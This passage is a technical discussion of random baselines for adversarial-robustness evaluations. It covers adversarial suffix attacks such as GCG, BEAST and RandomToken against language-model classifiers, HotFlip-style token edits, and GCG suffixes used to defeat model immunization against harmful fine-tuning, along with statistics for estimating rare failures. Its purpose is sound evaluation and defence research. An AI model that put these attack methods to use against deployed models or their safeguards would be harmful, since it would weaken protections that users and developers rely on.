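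The paper's main proposal is an attack whose strength depends on the situation. Its example is a robot on a narrow bridge, where false readings make crossing impossible, although they would do little harm on open ground. Training under such an attack teaches the policy nothing, because no behaviour would succeed. The method therefore limits the strength in each state so that a fraction α of what is at stake remains achievable:

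$$Q_{\text{attacked}}\;\ge\;Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,\big(Q_{\text{clean}}-Q_{\text{worst}}\big).$$

Each Q is the return that the best policy for one condition could still collect from that point. The three conditions are the attack in question, the worst attack allowed, and no attack. With α = 0.6, the return under the attack must be at least 60% of the way from the worst case to the clean case. In practice, a learned critic estimates these values and sets the attack strength. Policies trained at α = 0.6 did consistently well under all three kinds of perturbation, including random directions.

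An attack of this kind chooses how hard to push in each state and in which direction. Noise of constant strength would differ from it in both. A matched control uses the attack's rule to set the strength in each state and draws only the direction at random. It has to apply the rule afresh at each step instead of replaying strengths from an attacked run, because the robot under random noise will soon be in a different state from the attacked one, and a strength meant for open ground might be used on the bridge. The control depends on the policy, since the rule comes from a critic trained on that policy, but it isolates the harm caused by the attack's choice of direction. To isolate the effect of the strength rule, the evaluator can keep the attack's directions and shuffle the strengths between steps.

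## Random baselines for text

A random baseline for text needs a substitute for ε, the bound on perturbation size. A random perturbation of a robot's observation can have the same length as an attack and differ only in direction. Text edits are discrete, and no single number measures how far "good" is from "god", "fine" or "not good".

### Choices in place of ε

*TextBugger* (2018), a paper on attacking models that classify reviews as positive or negative, measures the size of its perturbations in four ways. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. Euclidean distance compares vectors that represent words. Semantic similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,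 one for each whole text, that a neural network computes.

These measures can rank the same two edits in opposite orders. Replacing "awfully" with "terribly" takes six character edits and keeps the meaning of a review, while replacing "not" with "now" takes one and may reverse it. The attack in *TextBugger* therefore has to keep the semantic similarity above 0.8. But a second neural network computes that similarity, and such networks can wrongly give a high score to sentences that differ only by a "not".

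Most evaluations describe the edits instead of measuring a distance. A matched control then has to copy the attack in five respects:

- the unit of the edit, which may be a character, a token or a word
- the number of edits, as a count or as a share of the text
- the positions of the edits
- the source of the replacements, such as the whole vocabulary, a list of synonyms or the neighbouring keys on a keyboard
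- the rule for making sure that the correct answer survives

Fluent rewriting attacks, which rephrase a text freely, offer no fixed unit or positions to copy.

The number of edits is hard to interpret without the length of the text. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) appended ten tokens to film reviews of 100 to 1,000 tokens, which made them 1% to 10% longer. It also appended ten tokens to the inputs of PasswordMatch, a task of deciding whether two passwords are identical. Those inputs have only 12 to 20 tokens, so they became 50% to 83% longer.

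The source of the replacements matters too. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, made random edits to 300 passages from Wikipedia and measured how well GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, could predict the result. Their score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL),

$$\text{NLL}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t}),$$

where T is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. On clean text GPT-2 averaged 3.92, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in fifty. Higher scores mean worse predictions.

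| Random edit | 5% edited | 30% edited | 50% edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, replaced by any common character | 6.10 | 7.21 | 6.73 |
| Characters, replaced by a neighbouring key | 5.91 | 7.19 | 6.96 |
| Tokens, replaced by any token in the vocabulary | 4.81 | 8.57 | 10.24 |
| Words, replaced by any alphabetic token | 4.67 | 7.38 | 8.56 |
| Words, replaced by a synonym | 4.21 | 5.43 | 6.07 |

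The last two rows use the same unit and the same 30% rate. Substituting arbitrary words raises the NLL by 3.46, while substituting synonyms raises it by 1.51. Part of that difference may arise because the synonym list has no entry for words such as "the". Still, an attack that may only use synonyms needs a control that draws random synonyms. A control that drew from the whole vocabulary would do so much harm that the attacker's choice of synonyms would look useless.

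In tasks that have a correct answer, such as classification, a random change to the text can also change that answer. Howe and colleagues append nonsense to the text, which leaves the original words in place. Two of their tasks are generated by a program and include an instruction to ignore anything after the relevant words, so the answer can't change. For the other tasks, they checked a random sample by hand to see whether the answer had changed.

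When an attack replaces words, the sample checked for changes in the correct answer should come from the attack's successes. A search for edits that change the classifier's answer will also find edits that change the correct answer, far more often than random replacement does. If the attack replaces "dull" with "delightful", for example, the classifier's answer should change. Counting such cases as classifier errors inflates the attack's success rate much more than the random baseline's.

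### One character, several tokens

A program called a tokenizer splits a text into tokens before the language model processes it. A common word is usually a single token, but the tokenizer splits a misspelled word into several.

*TextBugger* misspells "foolish" as "fo0lish", with a zero in place of the second "o". If a tokenizer encodes "foolish" as one token but splits "fo0lish" into "fo", "0" and "lish", this one-character change replaces one token with three and shifts every later token by two places. Replacing "foolish" with "silly" changes at least five characters, but it may change only one token and leave the others in place.

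The same edit rate perturbs text more when applied to characters than to tokens. If each character has a 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing an error, and the tokenizer breaks many of the altered words into fragments. At a 5% token rate, only one token in twenty changes. This helps explain why, in the results of Chan and colleagues, editing 5% of characters raised GPT-2's NLL by 2.18, while editing 5% of tokens raised it by only 0.89.

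The NLL in the table's character rows can also mislead. For random characters, it fell from 7.21 to 6.73 as corruption rose from 30% to 50%, even though the texts GPT-2 wrote in response drifted further from those it wrote after clean input. This is probably because the NLL is averaged per token. Badly garbled text consists largely of tokens one or two characters long, which become easier to predict once the model has processed a stretch of them. With fewer than a hundred characters to choose from, the next character is also easier to predict than a word. The total NLL of the passage, or the NLL per original character, would not fall just because the corruption produced more tokens.

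A random control for a character-level attack should edit the same number of characters as the attack, and the evaluator should then compare how many tokens each changed. If the attack typically breaks words into more fragments than the control does, some of its advantage comes from the tokenizer. The evaluator can remove that part of the advantage by redrawing the random edits until the token counts match. Redrawing uses the tokenizer but not the model's outputs, so it doesn't directly favour harmful edits.

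Token-level edits can create sequences that nobody could produce by typing, if the evaluator feeds token IDs straight into the model. For example, the adjacent tokens "in" and "side" spell "inside", which the tokenizer may encode as one token. If the attack has to come through conversion to text and back unchanged, the random control should too.

### RandomToken

Howe and colleagues avoid most of these complications by adding tokens instead of altering any. Their RandomToken baseline, which the opening section described in outline, works as follows:

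1. Take an input that the classifier gets right.
2. Draw ten tokens independently and uniformly from the model's vocabulary.
3. Put them after the text, just before the prompt that asks for an answer.
4. Run the classifier once. If it errs, stop and count a success.
5. If it is still right, discard all ten tokens and draw again.
6. After 1,280 failed draws, return the last suffix and count a failure.

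They compared it with two attacks, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) and BEAST. GCG starts from an arbitrary ten-token suffix. In each iteration, it uses gradients to propose single-token replacements, tests 128 of the resulting suffixes and keeps the best. BEAST builds a suffix one token at a time from a language model's suggestions and keeps the seven most promising partial suffixes at each step.

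| | RandomToken | GCG | BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix length | 10 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens |
| Source of tokens | Uniform over the vocabulary | Replacements suggested by gradients | Samples from a small language model |
| Iterations | 1,280 | 10 or 2, depending on the task | 25 |
| Model families | Pythia | Pythia and Qwen2.5 | Pythia and Qwen2.5 |

RandomToken closely matches GCG in unit, number and position. When GCG ran for ten iterations, it also tested as many suffixes as RandomToken (10 × 128 = 1,280), although its full search budget includes the gradients. RandomToken matches BEAST poorly, because BEAST's suffixes are two and a half times as long and consist of tokens that are likely under a language model. A proper control for BEAST would sample 25 tokens from the same small language model and use them without selection.

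On three of the six classification tasks, GCG ran for only two iterations and could replace at most two of its ten tokens, so its final suffix was mostly the arbitrary string it started with. Testing that string alone would take one extra classifier run per input and would show how many of the successful attacks would have worked without the search.

Howe and colleagues plot the success rates by model size. The Pythia models, all trained on the same data, range here from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion. Howe and colleagues conclude that, without training on attacks, size alone doesn't reliably make a model more robust. Larger Pythia models consistently needed more attack iterations than smaller ones to reach a given success rate, while the Qwen2.5 sizes needed similar numbers. Without RandomToken results for Qwen2.5, it is unclear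 whether those models tolerate random suffixes equally well at every size.

For Pythia, the appendix shows how quickly attack success rises with the attacker's compute, measured relative to the model's training compute. On spam detection and film reviews, success generally rose more slowly for larger models under both RandomToken and GCG. Part of the larger models' advantage may therefore be a greater tolerance for nonsense at the end of a text, rather than a specific resistance to well-chosen tokens.

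Other combinations of attack and task don't follow this pattern. Under BEAST, attack success on spam detection rose faster for larger Pythia models. On WordLength, where the model compares the lengths of two words, larger models were less robust under RandomToken, and size hardly mattered under GCG. Whether larger models are more robust therefore depends on the attack and the task, even within one model family.

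Chance differences between trained models make it harder to compare models by size. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, an early version of the study, Howe and colleagues varied the pretraining checkpoint and the random starting values of the classification layer. These changes affected robustness at least as much as a tenfold change in model size. Evaluators should therefore run both the attack and the random baseline on each trained copy and compare the two results for that copy.

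### Training on random suffixes

RandomToken can also supply training data, so researchers can repeat the earlier comparison between training on attacks and training on noise, this time for text. Howe and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about which models benefit in the two versions of their study.

In the early version, Pythia classifiers were trained on successful RandomToken suffixes and then attacked with ten iterations of GCG. GCG's success rate fell below 25% after four rounds of training for models with more than 100 million parameters, but it was still near 70% after ten rounds for smaller models. The paper suggested that this transfer of robustness from RandomToken to GCG might emerge with scale.

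In the final version, small models benefited more than larger ones. GCG's success rate against the small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models recognise attacks by simple rules, so any examples with strange endings help them, whereas large models need more sophisticated examples. The later tests used GCG with up to 128 iterations, so the large models may have done well earlier because the attack was weak. The training procedure also changed between versions, so the cause of the reversal is uncertain.

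Training on GCG suffixes worked much better, bringing GCG's success rate below 5% for models of all sizes. The protection carried over to BEAST, so it wasn't specific to GCG. The choice of tokens therefore seems to matter in training, as the direction of each pixel change did for Goodfellow and colleagues' digits. Even the random suffixes were selected to some extent, since the search stopped when it found one that fooled the classifier.

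### Keeping the most harmful draw

He et al. changed RandomToken slightly in July 2026. Their version still redraws all ten tokens together and stops at the first success, but if none of 500 draws succeeds, it returns the suffix with the highest loss instead of the last one.

Selecting the suffix with the highest loss can't change the attack's success rate against a classifier with two labels. Such a classifier errs when it gives the correct label a probability below one half, which is the same as a loss above log 2. The suffix with the highest loss therefore causes an error if any suffix does, and in that case the search has already stopped. The selection matters only if the evaluator reports the average loss or trains on the failed suffixes.

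He et al. ran RandomToken and ten-iteration GCG on 100 inputs per task. The table gives their results for undefended classifiers.

| Task and model | Accuracy before attack | RandomToken success | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| Film reviews, Qwen-2.5-3B | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Film reviews, Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 73% | 97% |
| Spam, Pythia-1.4B | 99% | 55% | 96% |
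| PasswordMatch, Pythia-1.4B | 92% | 92% | 92% |

The paper defines success as a share of all inputs tested, so it can't exceed the classifier's accuracy before the attack. On PasswordMatch, both methods reached that limit, flipping every input the classifier had got right, so the comparison can't show whether choosing the tokens matters. The suffix there was also nearly as long as the input, which makes the classifier's failure less surprising.

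On film reviews, gradients added little against Llama and Qwen because random redrawing already found a harmful suffix for almost every input. They added a lot against Pythia, particularly on spam, where GCG succeeded on 41 more inputs out of 100 than random redrawing did. How much gradients help therefore depends heavily on the classifier, even with the same suffix length and number of draws.

Each search had up to 500 draws, so none of these figures measures the harm of a single random suffix. The outcome of the first draw for each input would measure it, and the search already produces that outcome.

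The random column can show that a defence is weaker than the GCG column alone suggests. The defence proposed by He and colleagues trains a small correction to the model's internal activations. On Qwen, it reduced GCG's success from 99% to 26%, but RandomToken still succeeded on 38% of inputs. At least 38% of the inputs therefore have a harmful ten-token suffix, and GCG failed on some of these inputs despite testing up to 1,280 suffixes per input, compared with RandomToken's 500.

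He et al. suggest that random suffixes cover a broader range than the perturbations used in training, and that they exploit the classifier's bias toward relabeling negative reviews as positive. GCG may also be limited by changing one token at a time, which keeps it near its starting string. Splitting the success rate by label would test the bias explanation, because a classifier that labeled any text followed by nonsense as positive would misclassify every negative review and no positive ones.

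### A random token at every edited position

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues published a closer match, a control that copies the attack position by position. Their attack follows an older method called HotFlip and raises the NLL of a passage:

1. Choose a share p of the token positions at random.
2. At each position, use the gradient to estimate how much every token in the vocabulary would raise the loss, and shortlist the top 50.
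3. Run the model on each shortlisted replacement and pick the one with the highest loss.
4. Keep it only if the loss is higher than with the original token.

The estimate multiplies the gradient by the difference between two embeddings, the vectors that represent the new and the old token inside the model:

$$\text{estimated rise}=(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})\cdot\nabla_{e}\,\text{loss}.$$

For the control, Chan and colleagues put a token drawn uniformly at random at every position where the attack had kept an edit. The attack may leave some of the chosen positions alone, in which case a control that edited all of them would contain more edits than the attack.

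The table gives the mean NLL for both, with the attack's lead over the control, for four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5.

| Model | Random, 5% | Attack, 5% | Lead | Random, 30% | Attack, 30% | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.81 | 5.38 | 0.57 | 8.52 | 11.03 | 2.51 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.54 | 5.07 | 0.53 | 8.41 | 9.87 | 1.46 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.38 | 5.03 | 0.65 | 8.35 | 10.68 | 2.33 |
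| GPT-2 XL | 4.29 | 4.89 | 0.60 | 8.29 | 10.34 | 2.05 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.22 | 4.81 | 0.59 | 8.87 | 10.09 | 1.22 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.92 | 4.48 | 0.56 | 8.61 | 9.80 | 1.19 |

The attack leads everywhere, and with 300 passages behind each mean, even the smallest lead is well beyond sampling error. For the smallest GPT-2, whose clean score is 3.92, the noise share from the section on continuous control works here too:

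$$\frac{4.81-3.92}{5.38-3.92}\approx 61\%\quad\text{at 5\%},\qquad \frac{8.52-3.92}{11.03-3.92}\approx 65\%\quad\text{at 30\%}.$$

Random tokens at the same positions thus account for almost two-thirds of the rise, and the choice of replacement accounts for the rest.

It is less clear what makes up this rise. Under the paper's formula, the model has to predict the perturbed text, including the new tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and no model can average an NLL below log 50,257, or 10.82, on tokens drawn uniformly from it. At a 5% edit rate, the random tokens alone must therefore raise the average by about 0.05 × (10.82 − 3.92) = 0.35, which is 39% of the control's rise of 0.89. At 30%, the same calculation gives 2.07 out of 4.60, or 45%. This part of the rise would appear even if the model predicted the untouched words as well as before.

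The calculation assumes that the attack kept an edit at nearly every chosen position. That seems likely, because the control's scores almost equal those from replacing the full 5% or 30% of tokens at random.

The attack can exploit the same feature of the score by choosing tokens that are very improbable in context, regardless of their effect on the words that follow. At 30%, GPT-2's attacked score is 11.03, worse than the 10.82 it would get by giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Scoring only the unedited tokens would separate damage to the model's predictions from the improbability of the replacements. The comparison would be exact, because the attack and its control leave the same tokens unedited.

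Chan and colleagues also report output divergence, the edit distance between a model's outputs on clean and perturbed input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The clean value is zero by definition, so the noise share can be computed for all six models. It is 69% to 75% at a 5% edit rate and 89% to 95% at 30%. By this measure, random tokens caused most of the divergence, and at 30% the attacker's choice of edits hardly mattered. The higher figure is partly due to the scale, because divergence can't exceed 1. Once random tokens have made the output unrelated to the original, an attack can't increase the divergence much further.

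Chan and colleagues also varied the length of the shortlist for GPT-2 at 30%. Mean NLL was 8.52 for random tokens and 8.91 when the attack used only the candidate ranked highest by gradient. It rose to 11.03 with 50 candidates and 11.65 with 100. This suggests that about 84% of the 50-candidate attack's lead over the random-token control came from trying more candidates, and 16% from using the top-ranked one.

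The gradient's weakness is expected, because it predicts the effect of a tiny step away from the current embedding, while replacing a token means jumping to a different embedding. The single-candidate attack probably also made fewer edits, since it kept the original token whenever its only candidate failed to raise the loss. The control at 8.52 edited the same positions as the 50-candidate attack, so the split between 84% and 16% is approximate.

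A random shortlist would show how much the gradient contributes. At each position, the evaluator would draw 50 tokens at random, run the model on all of them and keep the most harmful. If the result were close to 11.03, trial and error would explain most of the attack's lead. If it stayed near 9, the gradient would be useful for finding good candidates, even though it ranks them badly. Chan and colleagues tested only gradient-selected shortlists.

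### Choosing where and choosing what

An attack on text can choose where to edit and what to put there. Chan and colleagues randomised the positions in both the attack and the control, so their results concern only the choice of replacements. Suffix attacks can edit only the end of the text. Measuring the value of choosing positions requires a different experiment, and the random baseline in *TextBugger* shows how easy it is to confuse the two choices.

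That baseline modified a random 10% of the words in each sentence. Across three classifiers and two sets of film reviews, it changed the label in only 0.8% to 2.7% of cases. The attack succeeded in 80% to 95% of cases while changing 4% to 10% of the words. On the longer reviews, which average 216 words, the baseline modified about 22 words and the attack 9 to 15. The attack made no more edits than the baseline, so its much higher success rate must come from the choice of edits.

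*TextBugger* concludes that an attack must choose important words to succeed. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the attack differed from the baseline in three ways. It used gradients to pick influential words. It tried five changes to each word, such as deleting a letter or substituting a similar word, and kept the one that most reduced the classifier's confidence. It also checked the label after every edit and stopped once it changed. Any of these differences could have produced much of the attack's advantage over the baseline.

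Four runs would separate the effect of the choice of position from the effect of the choice of replacement. The success rates in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Random replacement | Chosen replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 2% | 10% |
| Chosen positions | 30% | 85% |

Choosing positions alone adds 28 percentage points here, and choosing replacements alone adds 8. If these effects added up, making both choices would bring the rate to 38%. The remaining 47 points appear only when the attacker makes both choices, so crediting them to either one would be arbitrary. All four runs should make the same number of edits and check the label equally often, to remove the advantage of stopping early.

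The chosen positions can come from a score that involves no replacement. When *TextBugger* has no access to gradients, it rates each word by how much the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls when the word disappears:

$$C_j=F_y(x)-F_y(x\text{ without word }j).$$

An evaluator can rank the words by this score, edit the top few and choose the replacements at random. *TextBugger* used this version of the attack on ten sentiment-analysis services and models, and it succeeded on 66% to 100% of inputs. The paper compared those results with an older attack but not with random edits, so the low random rates from the first experiment may not hold for these systems.

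Replacing the words that most influence a good classifier can change the correct answer, because they are often the words that tell a human reader whether the review is positive. If a random token replaces "terrible" in "a terrible film", the reader can no longer tell, and the classifier's new answer is not evidence of a weakness. At those positions, the baseline should instead choose randomly among the attack's own five changes, since a reader can usually still make out a misspelled "terrible".

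## Matching the search budget

Suppose an evaluator runs a model on N random perturbations of one input. The first result shows whether a single random perturbation caused an error. The share of the N perturbations that caused an error estimates p, the probability that a random perturbation causes one. A larger N makes this estimate more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. The evaluator can also check whether any of the N perturbations caused an error, and adding more perturbations can only change that answer from no to yes.

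This last figure, the worst of N, is the result of a search, as the opening section explained for RandomToken.

If the draws are independent, all N leave the answer correct with probability (1 − p)^N, which gives the formula from the opening section:

$$P(\text{at least one of }N\text{ draws causes an error})=1-(1-p)^N .$$

An evaluator who completes all N draws can report both p and the worst of N from the same runs. Stopping at the first error saves model calls but makes p harder to estimate. Dividing one by the number of draws needed to find an error gives too high an estimate on average. For an input with p = 2%, the average is 8%, because an occasional early error produces a very large value.

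### Inputs that differ

The formula applies to a single input, while an attack success rate is an average over many. If every input has p = 0.02, 25 draws break about 40% of them. If half the inputs have p = 0.04 and the other half have p = 0, a single draw still breaks 2% on average, but 25 draws break only 32%, and no number of draws can break more than 50%. The table adds two other distributions of p with the same 2% average.

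| Harm probability per draw | 1 draw | 25 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every input | 2% | 40% | 87% | 100% |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 4% | 2% | 37% | 76% | 97.5% |
| 4% for half the inputs, 0 for the rest | 2% | 32% | 49% | 50% |
| 100% for 2% of inputs, 0 for the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

When p varies between inputs, the worst-of-N rate is always lower than it would be if every input had the average p. Extra draws add little on an input that the first few have already broken, and nothing on an input that no draw can break.

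A worst-of-N rate gives very little information about single draws. In He and colleagues' suffix experiments, up to 500 random draws broke 55 of the 99 emails that a Pythia spam classifier had labeled correctly. If all the emails were equally vulnerable, a single random suffix would break 0.16% of them. If 55 emails failed under every suffix and the other 44 under none, a single suffix would break 56%. The published rate is compatible with both figures and everything between them.

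The robustness ranking of two models can also reverse as N grows. Suppose model A has p = 1% on every input, while model B has p = 10% on 30% of its inputs and 0 on the rest. After 25 draws, the search has broken 22% of A's inputs and 28% of B's, so A looks more robust. After 100 draws, it has broken 63% of A's and 30% of B's. Plotting success rate against N shows this reversal, which can't be seen from results at a single budget.

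Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the general shape of such curves. They started from a puzzle in earlier results on language models that attempt a task repeatedly. On each task, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k, but the success rate averaged over tasks approached 100% much more slowly, with its negative logarithm falling as a power of k. Close to 100%, that negative logarithm nearly equals the share of tasks still unsolved.

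The explanation lies in the tasks with very small p. If D is the distribution of p over tasks, the average success rate is

$$1-\mathbb{E}_{p\sim D}\big[(1-p)^k\big].$$

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of D near zero behaves like C·p^(b−1), the negative logarithm behaves like C·Γ(b)·k^(−b) for large k, where Γ is the gamma function. They also proved the converse under mild conditions. The evenly spread row in the table has b = 1 and C = 25, so about 25/k of its inputs survive k draws, or 2.5% at 1,000 draws. With b = 0.3, ten times as many draws would only halve the survivors.

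They checked this on data from Pythia models solving 128 mathematics problems, and from repeated attempts to get several commercial and open models to give harmful answers to 159 requests. One model, Llama 3 8B, departed from the power law because every request succeeded against it within the budget, leaving no long tail of nearly impossible requests.

An evaluator can't measure a p much below one over the number of draws. Schaeffer and colleagues get around this by counting how many tasks fall into that unmeasured range and fitting a smooth distribution with the same share there. On synthetic data, this predicted the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the success curve. However, the method assumes that the distribution is smooth. If some inputs have p exactly zero, as in the half-and-half row, the curve levels off at a ceiling that the fitted distribution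 can't produce. An input that has survived 1,000 draws could have a p of zero or a very small positive p.

### Units of effort

A fair comparison gives random search as much effort as the attack, measured in the same unit. Evaluating a random draw takes one forward pass through the network. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass needs roughly twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, so a gradient takes about as much computation as three random draws. The choice of unit affects which method performs better in the comparison.

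| Unit held equal | Which method it favours |
|---|---|
| Model calls | Gradient attacks, if a gradient counts as one call |
| Candidates considered | Whichever method spends more on each candidate |
| Arithmetic operations | Neither directly, though it ignores how well each method uses the hardware |
| Wall-clock time | Random search on parallel hardware, because no draw has to wait for another |

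For projected gradient descent with 40 steps, the random baseline gets 40 draws if the budget is matched by calls and 120 if it is matched by operations. For ten iterations of GCG, the choice hardly matters, because the gradients add the equivalent of only about 30 forward passes to the 1,280 used to test candidates.

The choice of unit matters much more for other searches. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, looked for starting positions from which a simulated humanoid would fall over. Random testing drew a position, ran an episode and repeated until the humanoid fell. Their alternative first trained a second network to predict falls from the starting position. Each round then drew 10,000 positions and ran an episode only from the one with the highest predicted risk, until the humanoid fell. The table gives median figures from five trained agents.

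| Unit | Random testing | Learned predictor | Advantage of predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes run during the search | 110,000 | 33 | about 3,100 times |
| Time, including training the predictor | 77 hours | 76 minutes | 61 times |
| Starting positions considered | 110,000 | 330,000 | a third |
| Episodes, including the predictor's training data | 110,000 | about 200,000 | about half |

The first row is the right one for a physical robot, where running episodes costs far more than computation. The last row counts about 200,000 episodes recorded during the agent's training toward the predictor's budget. Uesato and colleagues already had those episodes, so they could leave them out of the budget. An outside evaluator who received only the finished agent would have to obtain them or do without.

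Comparing models raises a further problem, because a forward pass takes more compute in a larger model. Howe and colleagues express the attacker's operations as a share of the operations used in pretraining, the model's initial training on a large body of text. Within one model family, the compute needed to process a token grows with the number of parameters in both attack and training, so model size roughly cancels out and an equal share allows about the same number of model calls at every size.

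A search budget set as a fixed share of pretraining compute allows different numbers of tokens for different model families. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, so the same share lets an attacker put about 60 times as many tokens through Qwen2.5. Estimates of operations can also be wrong. Howe and colleagues had to adjust their Pythia results by hand because of a bug in the code that counted operations. If a paper also reports the raw number of iterations and candidates, readers can redo the conversion.

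The budget should include failed attempts at setting up the attack. An evaluator who tries twenty step sizes and reports the most damaging one has used twenty runs, so the random search should get the budget of all twenty. The two strongest attacks on the Hopper robot got more of these attempts than the random noise did.

### Random suffixes at GCG's own budget

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one of the strictest random controls for text in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*. Model immunization alters a model's parameters before release so that later training on harmful examples has little effect. In one experiment, the researchers added a 20-token suffix to the requests in the harmful training data, retrained three small language models on that data, and measured how often each model gave harmful answers to 358 other requests. Two judge models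 graded the answers separately.

GCG searched for the suffix over 250 steps with 512 candidates each, or 128,000 candidates in all. The control drew 128,000 suffixes uniformly from the same vocabulary and scored them with the same objective, but used no gradients. To save computation, it first scored every suffix on eight requests, then rescored the best 256 on all 238 training requests and kept the best one.

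GCG still led by 45.5 to 67.2 percentage points across the three models and two judges. The table gives the results for the model on which GCG led by 45.5 points.

| Suffix in the training data | Harmful answers, Llama-Guard-3-1B | Harmful answers, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Best of 128,000 random suffixes | 14.3% | 18.8% |
| GCG | 59.8% | 72.2% |

The best random suffix produced a rise 22% as large as GCG's under one judge and 23% as large under the other. Both methods had 128,000 tries and selected by the same objective. Comparing GCG with a single random suffix would have mixed the effect of its gradients with the effects of more tries and selection. GCG's 250 gradient computations added less than 1% to its operations, so the extra computation can't explain its lead.

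The control also avoids a bias that affects worst-of-N success rates. The search selected a suffix by its score on the training requests, and Li and colleagues then measured its effect on requests not used in the selection. The 14.3% is therefore a measurement of one suffix, not the highest of 128,000 measurements.

The gradient doesn't account for all of the lead, though. GCG also keeps its best suffix and improves it one token at a time, while the control draws a completely new suffix each time. To see how much this can matter, suppose each of the 20 tokens adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the score. The best of 128,000 complete redraws is then typically about 4.4 standard deviations above the average suffix. A search without gradients that spends the same 128,000 candidates on one position at a time, 6,400 for each, and keeps the best token at every position reaches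 about 17 standard deviations above the average.

Real tokens interact, so the actual gap may be smaller. Isolating the gradient's contribution would require a third search that changed one random token at a time and kept improvements. The experiment also has no arm with a single random suffix, so we don't know how much of the rise from 1.2% to 14.3% would come from adding any 20 tokens.

For images, Li and colleagues compared 40 gradient steps with random noise of the same maximum size, which matches the perturbation limit but not the search budget. On flower images, a classifier built on one immunized model scored 33.5% after ordinary training, 32.2% with noise added to the training images, and 39.3% with gradient-based perturbations. Trying more noise samples would probably have changed little, because an image has so many values to search over.

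### Failures too rare for random testing

When no draw causes a failure, random testing still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure with a probability above 95%. Three hundred runs without a failure therefore bound the rate at about 1%, with 95% confidence. Fifty episodes, the usual number in the robot experiments, can't rule out a failure in one episode out of 17.

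The runs have to be independent, and repeated draws on the same input aren't independent evidence about other inputs. Suppose 500 draws on each of 100 randomly chosen inputs cause no errors. The bound for a new input is about 3/100, not 3/50,000, because 3% of all inputs could fail under every draw and none of them happen to be in the sample. More draws per input tighten the bound only for those 100 inputs.

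Random testing takes many more trials when failures are rare. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company that can accept at most one crash per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the company would have to drive 300 million miles without a crash to show that it meets this limit. Their humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall would require about 330,000 episodes, more than its training took. When they ranked 50 versions of the humanoid by random testing, 36 had never fallen by the end, so the test couldn't rank those 36 against each other.

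Finding one fall with the learned predictor shows that the humanoid can fail, but not how often it does. To estimate the rate, Uesato and colleagues sampled risky starting positions more often than they would occur and corrected for it, a technique called importance sampling. If an ordinary run starts at x with probability density P(x) and the evaluator samples x with density Q(x), the estimate after n episodes is

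$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}\,c_t ,$$

where c_t is 1 if episode t ended in a fall and 0 otherwise. For example, if 1% of positions are risky and the evaluator runs only those, a fall in one episode out of 1,000 implies an overall rate of one in 100,000, provided the other positions never cause falls.

That proviso is the method's weak point, because the predictor learns from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often, and works only if the finished agent fails in similar ways. If the predictor rates a type of fall as nearly impossible, the sample will seldom include it, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues compared the estimates with rates from millions of random episodes. Importance sampling needed 15,000 episodes to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. This 34-fold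 advantage is far smaller than the 3,100-fold advantage in finding a single fall, because estimating a rate requires covering all the ways of failing.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take another route to rare failures. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query may produce an unwanted answer once in a thousand tries. They measure this probability for each query instead of recording only whether one answer was bad. If a deployed model then receives n queries with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is

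$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which reduces to the earlier formula when all the probabilities are equal. A hundred thousand queries with a probability of one in 100,000 each give a 63% chance of at least one bad answer.

Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a small test may contain none of the worst. The forecast extrapolates to them in four steps:

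1. Measure p for each of the m test queries and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and for each find the share of test queries that scored at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score. A result from the statistics of extremes implies that the line should be nearly straight for many distributions.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score there back into a probability.

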